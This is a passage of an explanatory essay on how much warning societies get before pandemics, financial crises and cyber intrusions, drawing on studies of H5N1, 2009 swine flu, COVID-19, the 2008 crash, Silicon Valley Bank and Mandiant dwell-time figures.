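A new disease usually starts with a few infections in one place, and health workers can sometimes end it there by treating or isolating everyone likely to pass it on. The containment window is the period when an outbreak is still small enough to stop at its source. A warning can help prevent a pandemic only if it comes before this window closes, which is often weeks before most of the deaths. A later warning can still give other countries time to slow the disease, prepare hospitals and start making a vaccine.

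### The 2005 model of containment

By August 2005 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had infected more than 100 people in Asia and killed more than 50. It did not yet spread easily from person to person, but health officials feared that it soon would. Ferguson, Cummings and colleagues (2005), in *Strategies for containing an emerging influenza pandemic in Southeast Asia*, asked whether governments could stop such a pandemic where it began. They simulated the households, schools and workplaces of the 85 million people living in Thailand and a strip of the neighbouring countries, and started the outbreak with one person in a rural area catching a new strain.

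The answer depended heavily on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. To bring it down to 1, health workers have to prevent this share of infections:

share to prevent = 1 − 1/R

That is a third of infections if R is 1.5, and 44% if R is 1.8.

The simplest plan was to give antiviral drugs to each patient's family, schoolmates and colleagues. If this began only after 20 cases, it reliably contained the virus only up to an R of about 1.25. Ferguson and colleagues thought a later start was realistic, because health workers might need to find ten cases to be sure the virus had changed, and decisions would take more time. Treating everyone within five kilometres of each case within two days could contain a virus with an R of 1.5 and used two million courses of drugs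 on average. Closing schools and workplaces and restricting travel further raised the highest R that could be contained. The researchers concluded that containment was feasible if R was below 1.8, drugs arrived within about 48 hours of each case and three million courses were available.

They also estimated that R was about 1.8 in the 1918 pandemic, so a virus that contagious would have been at the limit of what the plan could contain.

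In the simulation with an R of 1.5, the disease stayed mostly local for 30 days and became country-wide between days 60 and 90. These days count from the first infection, which nobody would notice at the time. Early in an outbreak, the number of new cases grows roughly like this:

growth factor = R^(days ÷ generation time)

The generation time is the average interval between one person's infection and the infections they cause, which the researchers put at 2.6 days. A week is about 2.7 generations, so a week's delay triples the cases with an R of 1.5 (1.5^2.7 ≈ 3) and multiplies them by nearly five with an R of 1.8. Even with an R of 1.5, a team that could have started with 25 new cases would face about 75 a week later and 225 the week after that. When containment worked in the simulation, the whole outbreak averaged fewer than 150 cases.

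A second model published the same day also found that drugs alone could contain viruses with an R of up to about 1.4. In CIDRAP News's *Two studies model containment strategies for pandemic flu* (2005), Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease expert at the University of Minnesota, said such papers "may placate policymakers who believe the planning puzzle has clear solutions". He asked how well anyone could detect the disease when it started. Ferguson and colleagues shared this worry, calling surveillance perhaps the greatest challenge. Their plan became less effective if health workers found fewer than 40% of infections, or 80% of people with recognisable symptoms.

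Later that month the drug company Roche promised the World Health Organization (WHO) three million courses of its antiviral drug, and the WHO then wrote a protocol for rapid containment. The plan assumed that someone would see the outbreak within weeks.

### The 2009 swine flu pandemic

The next pandemic did not start where planners were looking. Mexico's plan assumed that a new flu would come from East Asia and that the country would have six to ten weeks before its first cases, according to Hernández-Ávila and Alpuche-Aranda (2020), in *Mexico*. Instead, Mexico was one of the first countries affected, by a virus that came from pigs. (Another swine flu had prompted mass vaccination in the United States in 1976 and then failed to spread.)

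The earliest confirmed patient in the 2009 H1N1 pandemic fell ill in central Mexico on 24 February. According to *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* (Zhang, Lopez-Gatell and colleagues, 2013), outbreaks of respiratory illness appeared in several Mexican states in March, but it was flu season and each outbreak had a plausible local explanation. Residents of La Gloria, a town in Veracruz, blamed a large pig farm nearby.

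The United States identified the virus partly by luck. A navy laboratory in San Diego was trying out an experimental diagnostic device, and the trial required samples from patients whom doctors would not normally have tested. On 1 April the laboratory found a flu virus of unknown type in a child's sample. The sample went through two laboratories in Wisconsin before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified a new swine flu on 14 April.

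Mexican scientists had also found flu viruses they could not classify. On 16 April Mexican, American and Canadian officials discussed the Mexican outbreaks by telephone, but the Americans did not mention their new virus. Laboratories matched the Mexican and American cases on 23 April, and the WHO declared an international emergency two days later. The declaration came 60 days after the first confirmed case, about when the disease began to spread across a whole country in the 2005 model.

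Zhang and colleagues looked for points where officials could have moved faster and concluded that the global alert could have come at best about a week earlier, on 18 April. By then the virus had spread through Mexico and the United States, helped by Easter travel, so an extra week would probably not have contained it. Two of the four researchers had worked on the Mexican response, which gave them good information but also a reason to judge it leniently.

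Several internet services that scan the news for outbreaks had reported the illness in La Gloria by 10 April. In May the *Washington Post* quoted the medical director of one of them, Veratect, as saying "I suspect this is probably a false alarm." But in December he said he had been more worried about the illness than about anything else in years of surveillance work.

It is unclear whether ordinary surveillance could have caught the virus inside the window. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of 281 outbreaks in which the median time from start to discovery fell from 29.5 days in 1996 to 13.5 days in 2009. At the 2009 speed, someone would have noticed the new flu around 9 March. But a single outbreak of an unusual disease is much easier to notice than a new cause behind scattered cases of flu in flu season. Mexico's national laboratory received 35,000 samples between January and March. When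 scientists retested them later, they found the new virus in 59, but nobody had a test that could identify it when the samples arrived.

An earlier warning would also have exposed problems with the response. Mexico had stockpiled 1.3 million courses of the antiviral drug as bulk powder, expecting its public laboratories to prepare it for patients. But the laboratories had neither the equipment nor the legal authority, so Mexico could not have delivered drugs within 48 hours of each case.

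The 2009 warning came too late to contain the outbreak. It was more useful for making vaccines, which manufacturers produced within about five months. The vaccines came too late for the first wave (Turner, Doherty and Kelso, 2010, *Q&A*), but the United States could vaccinate people during its second wave that autumn. Mexico had shared its virus samples without asking for anything in return, but it received its first vaccine only in late December.

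### The first weeks of COVID-19

Before 2020, planners had again prepared mainly for a different virus from the one that came. Most influenza researchers expected the next pandemic to be influenza, and *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness* notes that the networks watching coronaviruses were much less developed. Scientists had been warning about coronaviruses since SARS, a deadly pneumonia that spread to 29 countries in 2003, but they did not know when one would cause a pandemic.

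Genetic evidence suggests that people first caught the COVID-19 virus between mid-October and late November 2019. Doctors in Wuhan identified the first cluster of patients on 21 December, according to *Preparedness needs research*, and tests for 22 known pathogens all came back negative. The city's health commission announced the outbreak on 31 December.

Officials then lost about three weeks by reassuring the public. The commission said it had found no clear evidence that the disease spread between people. The WHO repeated this on 14 January, a day after Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan. China acknowledged person-to-person spread on 20 January and closed off Wuhan on 23 January. The city's mayor said five million people had left by then.

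Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had acted a week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had acted three weeks earlier. The first figure is almost exactly what you would get if cases tripled every week. Acting three weeks earlier would have meant closing Wuhan on about 2 January, two days after the announcement of the outbreak, and China would still have had thousands of cases. So by the time the outside world heard of the disease, it was probably too late, or nearly too late, to contain it.

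Other governments had more time to protect their populations, but many told the public there was little to fear. Britain rated the risk to its population "low" on 22 January and raised it to "moderate" on 30 January, the day the WHO declared an international emergency. The CDC described the immediate risk to Americans as low for most of February. On 25 February one of its senior officials, Nancy Messonnier, said the virus would spread within the United States and only the timing was uncertain. The next day, President Donald Trump said the country's 15 cases would soon be "close to zero".

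The British government waited more than seven weeks after the WHO's declaration before ordering a lockdown on 23 March. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called February 2020 "a lost month" in the inquiry's *Module 2 Report* (2025) and found that ministers had relied in part on "misleading assurances" that the country was properly prepared. According to The Doctor, a magazine of the British Medical Association, the prime minister did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee about the virus until 2 March. Dunton (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports the inquiry's modelled estimate that over 20,000 fewer people might have died in England if the lockdown had begun a week earlier.

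The inquiry was written five years later with the benefit of hindsight, and Hallett acknowledged the need to judge the decisions in context. Ministers in February did not know how many people had the virus, and a lockdown was a drastic step that no modern British government had tried. But much of what Britain lacked, such as testing capacity and protective equipment, would have been worth having even if the threat had faded, and Britain did not use the warning to secure it.

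Taiwan's government, which had been through SARS, began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day Wuhan announced its cluster of pneumonia cases. Taiwan recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Being an island helped, but that does not fully explain the low toll, since Britain is also an island and had far more deaths.

### What the preparedness rankings predicted

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second, and both later had some of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries. But the index had also warned that no country was fully prepared, and the average score was only 40 out of 100.

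Researchers disagree about how badly the index did overall. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people predicted infection rates better. Ledesma and colleagues replied in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023 that simple comparisons make prepared countries look worse than they were, because they tend to have older populations and count deaths more completely. After adjusting for both, they found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality, although the United States remained a striking exception.

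Some of the second study's researchers had helped create the index, but the adjustments are reasonable. Age matters greatly for a disease that mostly kills old people. Most likely, the index measured useful things, such as laboratories and trained staff, but not whether political leaders would use them in time. Zhang and colleagues had made a similar criticism of American assessments after 2009, which measured things like laboratory capacity. That capacity would not have ensured that anyone connected the cases in California with those in Mexico.

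### Why SARS stopped and Omicron did not

SARS is the best example of health workers stopping a new disease, even though the warning came late. The first known case was in southern China in November 2002, but the WHO did not issue a global alert until 12 March 2003. By then the disease had reached Vietnam, Canada and Singapore. Health workers had no vaccine or proven drug, but by July they had ended the outbreak by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. There were about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths.

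They could do this because people with SARS rarely infected anyone before they felt ill. In 2004 Christophe Fraser, Ferguson and two colleagues showed why this matters so much. If health workers isolate every patient as soon as symptoms appear, each patient still infects this many people:

remaining R = R × share of infections passed on before symptoms

Each person with SARS infected about 3 others, and around a tenth of transmission at most came from people without symptoms. Isolating everyone with symptoms would therefore have cut the number infected by each case to about 0.3, so good but imperfect isolation would still end the outbreak. For the first strain of COVID-19, the rough figures are 2.5 and 45%, which give 1.1, so the outbreak would have kept growing even if everyone with symptoms had been isolated. SARS could therefore still be contained months after it had spread beyond its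 source, but it may have been too late to contain COVID-19 before anyone knew the disease existed.

Omicron, a variant of the COVID-19 virus, shows how little fast detection can achieve when a virus spreads easily. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa found it in samples taken in the second week of November 2021. South Africa reported it to the WHO on 24 November, and many governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. But scientists in the Netherlands later found Omicron in Dutch samples from 19 and 23 November, before the report. By mid-December, 77 countries had found cases.

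| Outbreak | Estimated start, or earliest known case | Alert to other countries | Weeks between | Contained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | November 2002 | 12 March 2003 | About 17 | Yes |
| 2009 swine flu | 24 February 2009 | 21 April 2009 | 8 | No |
| COVID-19 | October or November 2019 | 31 December 2019 | 5-11 | No |
| Omicron | Early October 2021 | 24 November 2021 | About 7 | No |

Health workers contained only one outbreak in the table, and it had the slowest alert. Four cases are too few to measure how much speed matters, and an earlier alert would certainly have saved lives in 2003. But anyone promising to contain the next disease has to assume something about how it will spread, which nobody can know before it appears.

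The Omicron warning still helped. Britain already had the vaccine and the clinics, so it could bring forward its offer of a booster dose for every adult by a month, to the end of December. A vaccine adapted to Omicron took until August 2022. Other countries then banned flights from South Africa, whose scientists had raised the alarm. The bans did not stop the virus, and they give countries a reason to report more slowly next time.

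### The promise to end the "Pandemic Era"

Another approach is to look for dangerous viruses in animals before any person catches them, which would add years of warning. From 2009 an American government programme called PREDICT searched for such viruses in more than 35 countries and found over 1,000. Its leaders then proposed the Global Virome Project, which would catalogue most of the unknown viruses that might infect people. In *Building a global atlas of zoonotic viruses*, Carroll, Watson and colleagues (2018) estimated that the project would cost $1.2 billion over ten years and that mammals and waterfowl carry more than 1.6 million unknown viruses, some 1,600 times as many as PREDICT had found.

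The project's founders made large promises. Carroll and Daszak (2018) wrote in *The Global Virome Project* that the project's outcome would be "the beginning of the end of the Pandemic Era". Jonna Mazet, who directed PREDICT, said in UC Davis' *Ambitious Global Virome Project Could Mark End of Pandemic Era* that "we can and will finally be able to identify future threats" and take steps to prevent the next pandemic.

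Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen (2018) argued in *Pandemics* that "no amount of DNA sequencing can tell us when or where" the next outbreak will appear. In an extract published by KFF as *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance*, they agreed that surveys of animal viruses would teach scientists a lot about evolution, but expected them to be of little practical use against outbreaks. They wanted funding to go toward watching for infections in people and giving poorer countries the technology to identify viruses quickly.

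Part of the difficulty is that dangerous viruses are so rare that even an accurate test would produce mostly false alarms. The project's founders estimated that between 650,000 and 840,000 of the unknown viruses could infect people, but very few of them could start a pandemic. Suppose 700,000 can infect people, ten of those could start a pandemic, and scientists have a test that identifies nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. Their list would contain about 7,000 viruses, only nine of them capable of starting a pandemic. No government could develop vaccines against them all, and the viruses would keep evolving after scientists had listed them.

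Supporters answer that even a small benefit would justify the cost. In *Relevance of national, regional and global virome projects on pandemics prediction, prevention*, Fonseca and Morel (2023) compare the $1.2 billion cost with an estimated $16 trillion in losses from COVID-19, and quote an argument that shortening the next pandemic by one month would justify the spending. They also say that a large catalogue would help laboratories identify a new virus faster. Morel helped found the project. They counted 243 papers citing the proposal and classed 96 as supportive and 13 as opposed, but this shows only that the idea is popular among people who cite it.

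The cost argument works only if the catalogue would shorten a pandemic, and COVID-19 gives limited support for that. Chinese scientists had the new virus's genome within about two weeks of the first cluster, and earlier research on bat coronaviruses helped them recognise what it was. Identification was already fast, and officials lost more time by denying that the disease was spreading. PREDICT had found SARS-like coronaviruses able to infect human cells, so it had identified the right kind of virus to fear. According to *Evolution of pathogen tolerance and emerging infections*, however, the programme gave no warning of the virus that caused COVID-19, and it ended a few weeks before the pandemic began.

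By December 2020 the project's leader had moved towards the critics. In *Preventing the Next Pandemic*, Carroll, Morzaria and colleagues (2020) describe the catalogue as a "snap shot in time" that could supply a watch list. They concede that it would not sustain the long-term monitoring needed and call for better detection of unusual clusters of illness in people. *Mitigating Future Respiratory Virus Pandemics* suggests testing people who work with animals as a cheaper compromise. Testing a farm worker's nose, for example, finds viruses that can already get into humans.

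Virus hunting may also start an outbreak if a collector or laboratory worker is infected. The US government launched a $125 million successor to PREDICT in 2021 and shut it down in 2023 after officials and outside scientists raised this fear, as BMJ Group's *Move follows concerns that the $125 million dollar project could inadvertently ignite* reports. The origin of COVID-19 is still unproven, so that case can't settle how large the risk is. The Global Virome Project has kept the slogan in the title of *GVP Marks the Beginning of the End of the Pandemic Era*.

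### Watching H5N1

H5N1, the virus that Ferguson and colleagues had in mind in 2005, has still not caused a pandemic, but it has spread much further among animals. *Dynamics of a Panzootic* (Jahid and Nolting, 2025) describes how a new branch of the virus reached the United States in late 2021 and went on to infect wild birds, poultry, cows, cats and people. The WHO counted 878 human cases worldwide between 2003 and July 2023, 458 of them fatal. The true death rate is probably lower than these figures suggest, since people with mild infections rarely get tested. By February 2025 nobody had recorded the American virus spreading from one person to another, but doctors had found that the virus in a critically ill patient in Canada had mutations that may help it adapt to mammals.

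Influenza gets more attention than any other potential pandemic virus. The WHO's influenza network is more than 65 years old and includes 143 national centres that collect and analyse flu viruses. Even so, American officials were surprised when H5N1 bird flu infected dairy cows. They announced the first infected herds in March 2024, and genetic evidence suggests that the virus had by then been spreading among cattle for about four months.

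Surveillance of people has been patchy too. When the CDC tested the blood of 115 dairy workers in Michigan and Colorado in the summer of 2024, eight had antibodies showing recent infection, and only four of them remembered being ill. The 2005 plan depended on health workers finding at least 40% of infections within days. They would probably do better once people started falling ill in clusters, but infections with few or no symptoms would still let an outbreak grow unseen.

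The United States has since reduced its monitoring. In June 2025 the National Institutes of Health ended a research network that studied how new viruses emerge, which halted work in regions connected to the Congo and Amazon basins, according to the health coalition GHTC. The CDC ended its emergency response to H5N1 that July, saying that human cases had become rare, and began publishing its testing figures monthly. Fewer reported cases can mean less disease or less testing, and it is hard to tell which without continuing to test. Osterholm had also pointed out in 2005 that birds keep supplying new virus, so a government that contained one outbreak of H5N1 in people might have to detect and contain another.

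## Financial crises: known weaknesses and unknown dates

A financial crisis needs a vulnerability and a trigger. A vulnerability is a weakness that builds up over years, such as heavy debt, inflated house prices or banks that depend on loans they must renew every few days. A trigger is the event that sets off the crisis, such as the failure of one lender. Economists can often measure a vulnerability years in advance, but the trigger may come without warning. The warning time therefore depends on whether a forecaster claims to foresee the vulnerability or the trigger.

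The more vulnerable a bank is, the smaller the shock that can make it fail. At the end of 2007, the investment bank Lehman Brothers held about $31 of assets for every $1 of its shareholders' money, so a fall of just over 3% in the value of those assets would have wiped that money out. Anyone who read the accounts could see this weakness, but nobody could list every event that might cause such a fall and say which would come first.

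A forecaster can correctly identify a financial weakness but give little useful guidance about when it will cause a crisis. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, asked in a speech how anyone would know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. American share prices roughly doubled over the next three years and then crashed. Even at the bottom of that crash, in October 2002, the S&P 500 index of large companies was slightly higher than on the day of the speech, so investors who sold that day could not have bought back at a lower price during the crash.

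### What officials said before 2008

Greenspan concluded that central banks could not reliably identify a bubble and should deal with the damage after it burst. In January 2004 he told a meeting of economists that the Fed's strategy of "addressing the bubble's consequences rather than the bubble itself" seemed to have succeeded. The 2001 recession had been mild. If the strategy always worked, nobody would need to see a crash coming, because central banks could respond effectively afterwards.

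But the losses of 2001 had fallen largely on shareholders, whereas in the housing boom households and banks bought houses and mortgages with borrowed money. The Fed cut its interest rate from 5.25% in September 2007 to almost zero by December 2008, and unemployment still reached 10% in October 2009. The cuts probably prevented something worse. Some economists think the strategy of cleaning up afterwards had encouraged the boom, because investors expected the Fed to rescue them. If so, the strategy made the danger harder to deal with, as Britain's Ten Year Rule had.

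Officials also believed that banks had made the system safer by bundling mortgages into securities and selling them around the world. In 2006 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its members' economies, wrote that such innovation was making the financial system "more resilient". But banks had kept or guaranteed many of these securities, and outsiders could not tell which banks would bear the losses.

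By early 2007 more and more subprime borrowers (people with poor credit records) were falling behind on their mortgages. On 28 March Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, told Congress in *The economic outlook* (Bernanke, 2007) that the effect on the wider economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained". He pointed out that subprime loans with variable interest rates were slightly less than 10% of all mortgages, and that other borrowers were still paying. He listed a worse housing slump among the risks and promised to "monitor this situation closely", but the Fed's main concern was still inflation.

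In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could not value their American mortgage securities, and banks became reluctant to lend to each other. At a later Joint Economic Committee hearing, Senator Charles Schumer told Bernanke that the subprime mess "has not been contained". Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, and panic spread around the world.

Bernanke explained the mistake in 2010 testimony to the commission investigating the crisis. He argued that subprime losses were a trigger, too small to account for the crisis by themselves, and that they did so much damage because of the banks' vulnerabilities, which included heavy borrowing and dependence on short-term loans. On this account, he had judged the size of the trigger fairly well in 2007 but missed how vulnerable the banks were to it.

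### Why the IMF's staff missed it

*IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, examined the warnings that IMF staff gave between 2004 and 2007. It assessed only whether the IMF had noticed the vulnerabilities and told its members about them, and found that the IMF had given few clear warnings. It did not blame the staff for missing the date or size of the crisis.

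The IMF paid too little attention to risks in the advanced economies. After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, it set up a regular exercise to identify countries at risk, but left these economies out. Staff thought a major crisis there was unlikely, and they relied on American and British officials to assess American and British banks. In confidential briefings to the IMF's board, they mentioned oil prices far more often than the banks' heavy borrowing.

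Some IMF staff saw the danger anyway. The IMF's twice-yearly report on financial stability mentioned many of the relevant risks, including complacent investors and complex products bought with borrowed money. But it did not indicate how large the losses might be, and the IMF's better-known economic outlook remained optimistic. The outlook's April 2007 edition described risks to the world economy as lower than in the previous September. In a later survey, almost half of the respondents who worked on particular regions said they seldom or never used the financial stability report.

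The IMF did press its members about a different crisis. Its staff feared that investors would suddenly abandon the dollar because the United States was borrowing heavily from abroad. In 2008, investors instead bought dollars for safety. The staff had correctly identified a vulnerability, and many analysts think the foreign money helped inflate American house prices, but the IMF generally did not make that connection.

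IMF staff had ignored or misread available figures on debt and risky lending, so missing data does not explain the failure. In April 2008 the IMF estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion, which some officials called alarmist. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office points out that staff produced that estimate without any additional data.

Staff also had incentives to agree with each other. Several senior people told the evaluators that a strong contrarian view could "ruin one's career", whereas nobody was punished for a conventional view that turned out wrong. Many felt they could not criticise the governments that were the IMF's largest shareholders. The evaluators acknowledged that they were writing with hindsight, but earlier reviewers had complained for more than a decade that departments did not share information. The IMF (2011) broadly accepted the findings and acknowledged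 that it had not warned "in a sufficiently early, pointed, and effective way".

### Rajan and the economists in Basel

In August 2005, the IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, presented a paper at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, which that year celebrated Greenspan's career. Rajan argued that fund managers had growing incentives to take hidden risks, and that new financial products could leave countries more exposed to turmoil. He warned that if investors lost confidence, banks might stop lending to each other and start a full-blown crisis. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, said at the meeting that he found the paper's premise largely misguided.

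Banks did stop trusting each other two years later, which probably left enough time for a useful response. In May 2009, after the worst of the panic, American regulators told ten large banks to raise about $75 billion in new capital within six months. Raising money would have been easier during the boom, but regulators would first have had to agree that banks needed it. The outcome was "warning unused".

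The IMF did not change its work programme or its main publications in response to Rajan's speech. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, staff most often explained this by saying they had thought such a crisis improbable, while others blamed a turf war over who should lead on financial questions. Rajan had also called such a crisis improbable, but he concluded that "we should be prepared for the low probability but highly costly ...". He and his colleagues seem to have disagreed less about the odds than about how to respond to a small chance of disaster, much as Szilard and Fermi did in 1939.

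Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel that serves central banks, had been worried for longer. In 2002 Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe argued that low inflation does not protect a country from a financial crisis. They proposed watching for periods when credit and asset prices had both risen far above trend. Borio and William White repeated the argument at the Jackson Hole conference in 2003 and urged central banks to restrain such booms before they collapsed. In its annual report of June 2007, the BIS noted that almost nobody had foreseen the Great Depression.

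The BIS economists were asking central banks to raise interest rates when inflation was low, which would eliminate jobs immediately in return for an uncertain benefit later. Bernanke and the economist Mark Gertler had argued that central banks should respond to asset prices only when they affected expected inflation. The BIS economists could not say when the boom would end, and American house prices kept rising for about three years after the 2003 speech. A central banker might reasonably have decided by 2005 that the warning was a false alarm. The BIS also could not make anyone follow its advice. White later served on the advisory group for the IMF evaluation.

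### How few recessions forecasters predict

Famous warnings like Rajan's do not show how often economists see trouble coming. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) counted 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014, defining a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell. Recessions made up 12% of the 1,306 country-years examined. The paper then checked whether the average private forecast had been for output to fall.

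| When the forecast was made | Recessions predicted | Recessions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 148 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 139 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 69 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 35 | 33 |

Forecasters predicted only 3% of the recessions by April of the year before each one. On average, they expected growth of about 3% in the countries whose economies were about to shrink. Even in October of the recession year, they missed almost a quarter of the recessions. The IMF's forecasts were no better, predicting six recessions by April of the year before. According to VoxEU, an economics website, forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 by the end of the previous year. They had done badly in earlier periods too.

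These figures make forecasters look slightly worse than they are. An economist who sees a 35% chance of recession will usually still forecast growth, because growth is more likely. Even forecasters who judge the odds perfectly should therefore rarely forecast a recession a year ahead. The average forecast showed a recession that early in 13 cases and was right in 5 of them, about three times the usual rate of recessions. The sample is small, but such a forecast probably deserves attention. Forecasters also sensed trouble more often than the table implies. By October of the year before, they had cut their forecasts for 134 of the 153 recessions, though not by nearly enough.

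An and colleagues considered whether forecasters lacked information or feared embarrassment, since a false alarm may hurt a reputation more than a correct one helps it. They found that forecasters also underestimate strong booms. Predicting a boom carries no obvious stigma, so this points more towards poor information or models, or a general reluctance to change one's mind, than fear of embarrassment.

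### Indicators of a coming crisis

Financial crises may be easier to predict than recessions because debt and asset prices rise slowly beforehand. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tested whether this was true of the 2008 crisis. They used data from 2006 or earlier on more than 60 possible causes in 107 countries, including house prices, share prices, bank regulation and foreign reserves. They measured the damage to each country by combining its 2008 changes in output, share prices, credit rating and exchange rate.

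Rose and Spiegel found that most of the commonly cited causes had no clear link to which countries suffered. They concluded that early-warning systems were unlikely to be accurate, since these must predict when a crisis will happen as well as which countries it will hit. When they updated the study a year later, they again found few reliable indicators.

Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *Predictable Financial Crises*. They studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and classed a country as in the "red zone" if, over the previous three years, its credit growth was in the top fifth of the historical range and its asset-price growth was in the top third. They paired business borrowing with share prices, and household borrowing with house prices.

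A country in the red zone, where credit and asset prices were both growing unusually fast, had about a 40% chance of a financial crisis within three years, compared with roughly 7% when neither was. Researchers who know about 2008 can choose indicators that fit it, but Borio and Lowe had picked the same combination in 2002, so at least the central idea did not come from hindsight.

The two studies mostly answer different questions. Rose and Spiegel compared countries within a single crisis, while Greenwood and colleagues compared booms with normal times over more than sixty years. In 2008 a country could suffer without having had its own boom, because its banks had bought American securities or its customers abroad had stopped buying. Rose and Spiegel deliberately ignored this kind of contagion, and much of the damage they measured may have come from it. An indicator that predicts where crises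 begin could therefore do badly at predicting where they spread.

The IMF evaluators observed that some of the worst-hit countries had had housing booms and rapid growth in consumer debt. That fits Rose and Spiegel's result, because other countries suffered without such booms.

Even the hopeful result is little help in predicting the date of a crisis. If the 40% chance is spread evenly over three years, the chance of a crisis in any given month is about 1.4% (1 − 0.6^(1/36) ≈ 0.014). About six in ten red zones pass without a crisis in the three years, so Miller's rule for scoring nuclear forecasts would count the signal as a prediction of no crisis. That rule is too strict for this purpose, because a government may want to act on odds well below 50%.

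Regulators can take some precautions without knowing when a crisis will come. VoxEU's *Predictable financial crises*, a summary of the research, recommends "a little more policing, and a little less firefighting". Regulators can make banks hold more capital during a boom, or limit how much people may borrow against a house. Such rules make a crisis less damaging if regulators start early enough.

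### A run that took one day

Once a crisis starts, there may be almost no time to respond. Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology companies, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Its published accounts showed that by the end of that year it had losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to keep, which it had not deducted from its $16 billion of capital. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became worried.

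On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and needed to raise money. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of its deposits, and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion on the morning of 10 March when regulators closed the bank. In September 2008, customers of Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, took ten days to withdraw $16.7 billion. By 2023 depositors could spread alarm in group chats and move their money by phone.

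The Fed's supervisors had known about many of the weaknesses. In a review published that April, the Fed counted 31 unresolved supervisory findings against the bank, about three times as many as similar banks had, and admitted that supervisors had not forced it to fix them quickly enough. The supervisors had months to deal with the vulnerability and used little of that time. Once the run began, the bank could not raise capital before its money ran out.

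On 12 March the government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which regulators closed that day, and the Fed offered emergency loans to other banks. Another large bank, First Republic, failed in May, but there was no general collapse. The cleanup went better than in 2008, largely because the government could use existing emergency powers over a weekend.

### Borrowing to build AI

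The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, is now warning about a weakness in how AI investment is financed, though nobody knows what will come of it. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer. The Bank thinks such connections make it more likely that trouble in one part of the financial system will spread to others.

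Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the biggest cloud-computing companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total and about 8% of all new bonds from companies with good credit ratings. These figures do not show whether any country is in Greenwood's red zone, which depends on how fast total business or household borrowing has grown. Much of this lending is also going to very profitable companies, unlike the mortgage lending of 2006.

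The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) had already raised concerns about AI debt and high share prices a year earlier. That same month, the Bank's policy committee lowered its benchmark for the capital British banks need from about 14% of their risk-weighted assets to 13%, because it judged that the banks had become safer. The judgment may be sound, since bond investors are providing much of the money for AI. But if the losses reach British banks anyway, critics will ask why officials lowered the benchmark while warning of danger.

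British banks had coped well with the swings in AI share prices up to November 2026, and the Bank still considered the financial system resilient. The summary of the November report gives no date or probability, so the Bank's warnings will be hard to score fairly, even if a crash in 2027 makes them look timely or a quiet decade makes them look like a false alarm.

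## Cybersecurity: intrusions, software flaws and ageing encryption

A bank run is obvious as soon as it starts, but a computer intrusion can go on for months before the victim notices. Security specialists use three intervals to describe how much warning defenders get and how much they need:

- **Dwell time** is how long an intruder stays in a network undetected. The warning comes only when it ends. If an intruder needs 30 days to find and copy the valuable files, a victim who notices after 14 days has 16 days left to stop the theft.
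- **Time to exploit** runs from the disclosure of a software flaw to its first use in an attack. It is the lead time for everyone who has to install the repair, and it is negative when attackers use the flaw first.
- **Migration time** is how long it takes to replace a broken or weakening standard wherever people use it. This is a response time, and it can exceed ten years.

### Intruders and software flaws

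Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes yearly figures from the break-ins it investigates. The median time before an intruder was detected fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 days in 2023, then rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 days in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) suggests that intruders have become better at evading detection. In spying cases the median was 122 days.

The long fall in median dwell time overstates how much detection has improved, because some intruders announce themselves. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and then demand money. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers in 44% of ransomware cases in 2025. This ends the dwell time, but only after the harm is done, so the spread of ransomware would have lowered the median even if defenders had got no better at detecting intrusions. Victims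 found the first sign themselves in 52% of all cases, up from 43% a year earlier, which is better evidence of progress.

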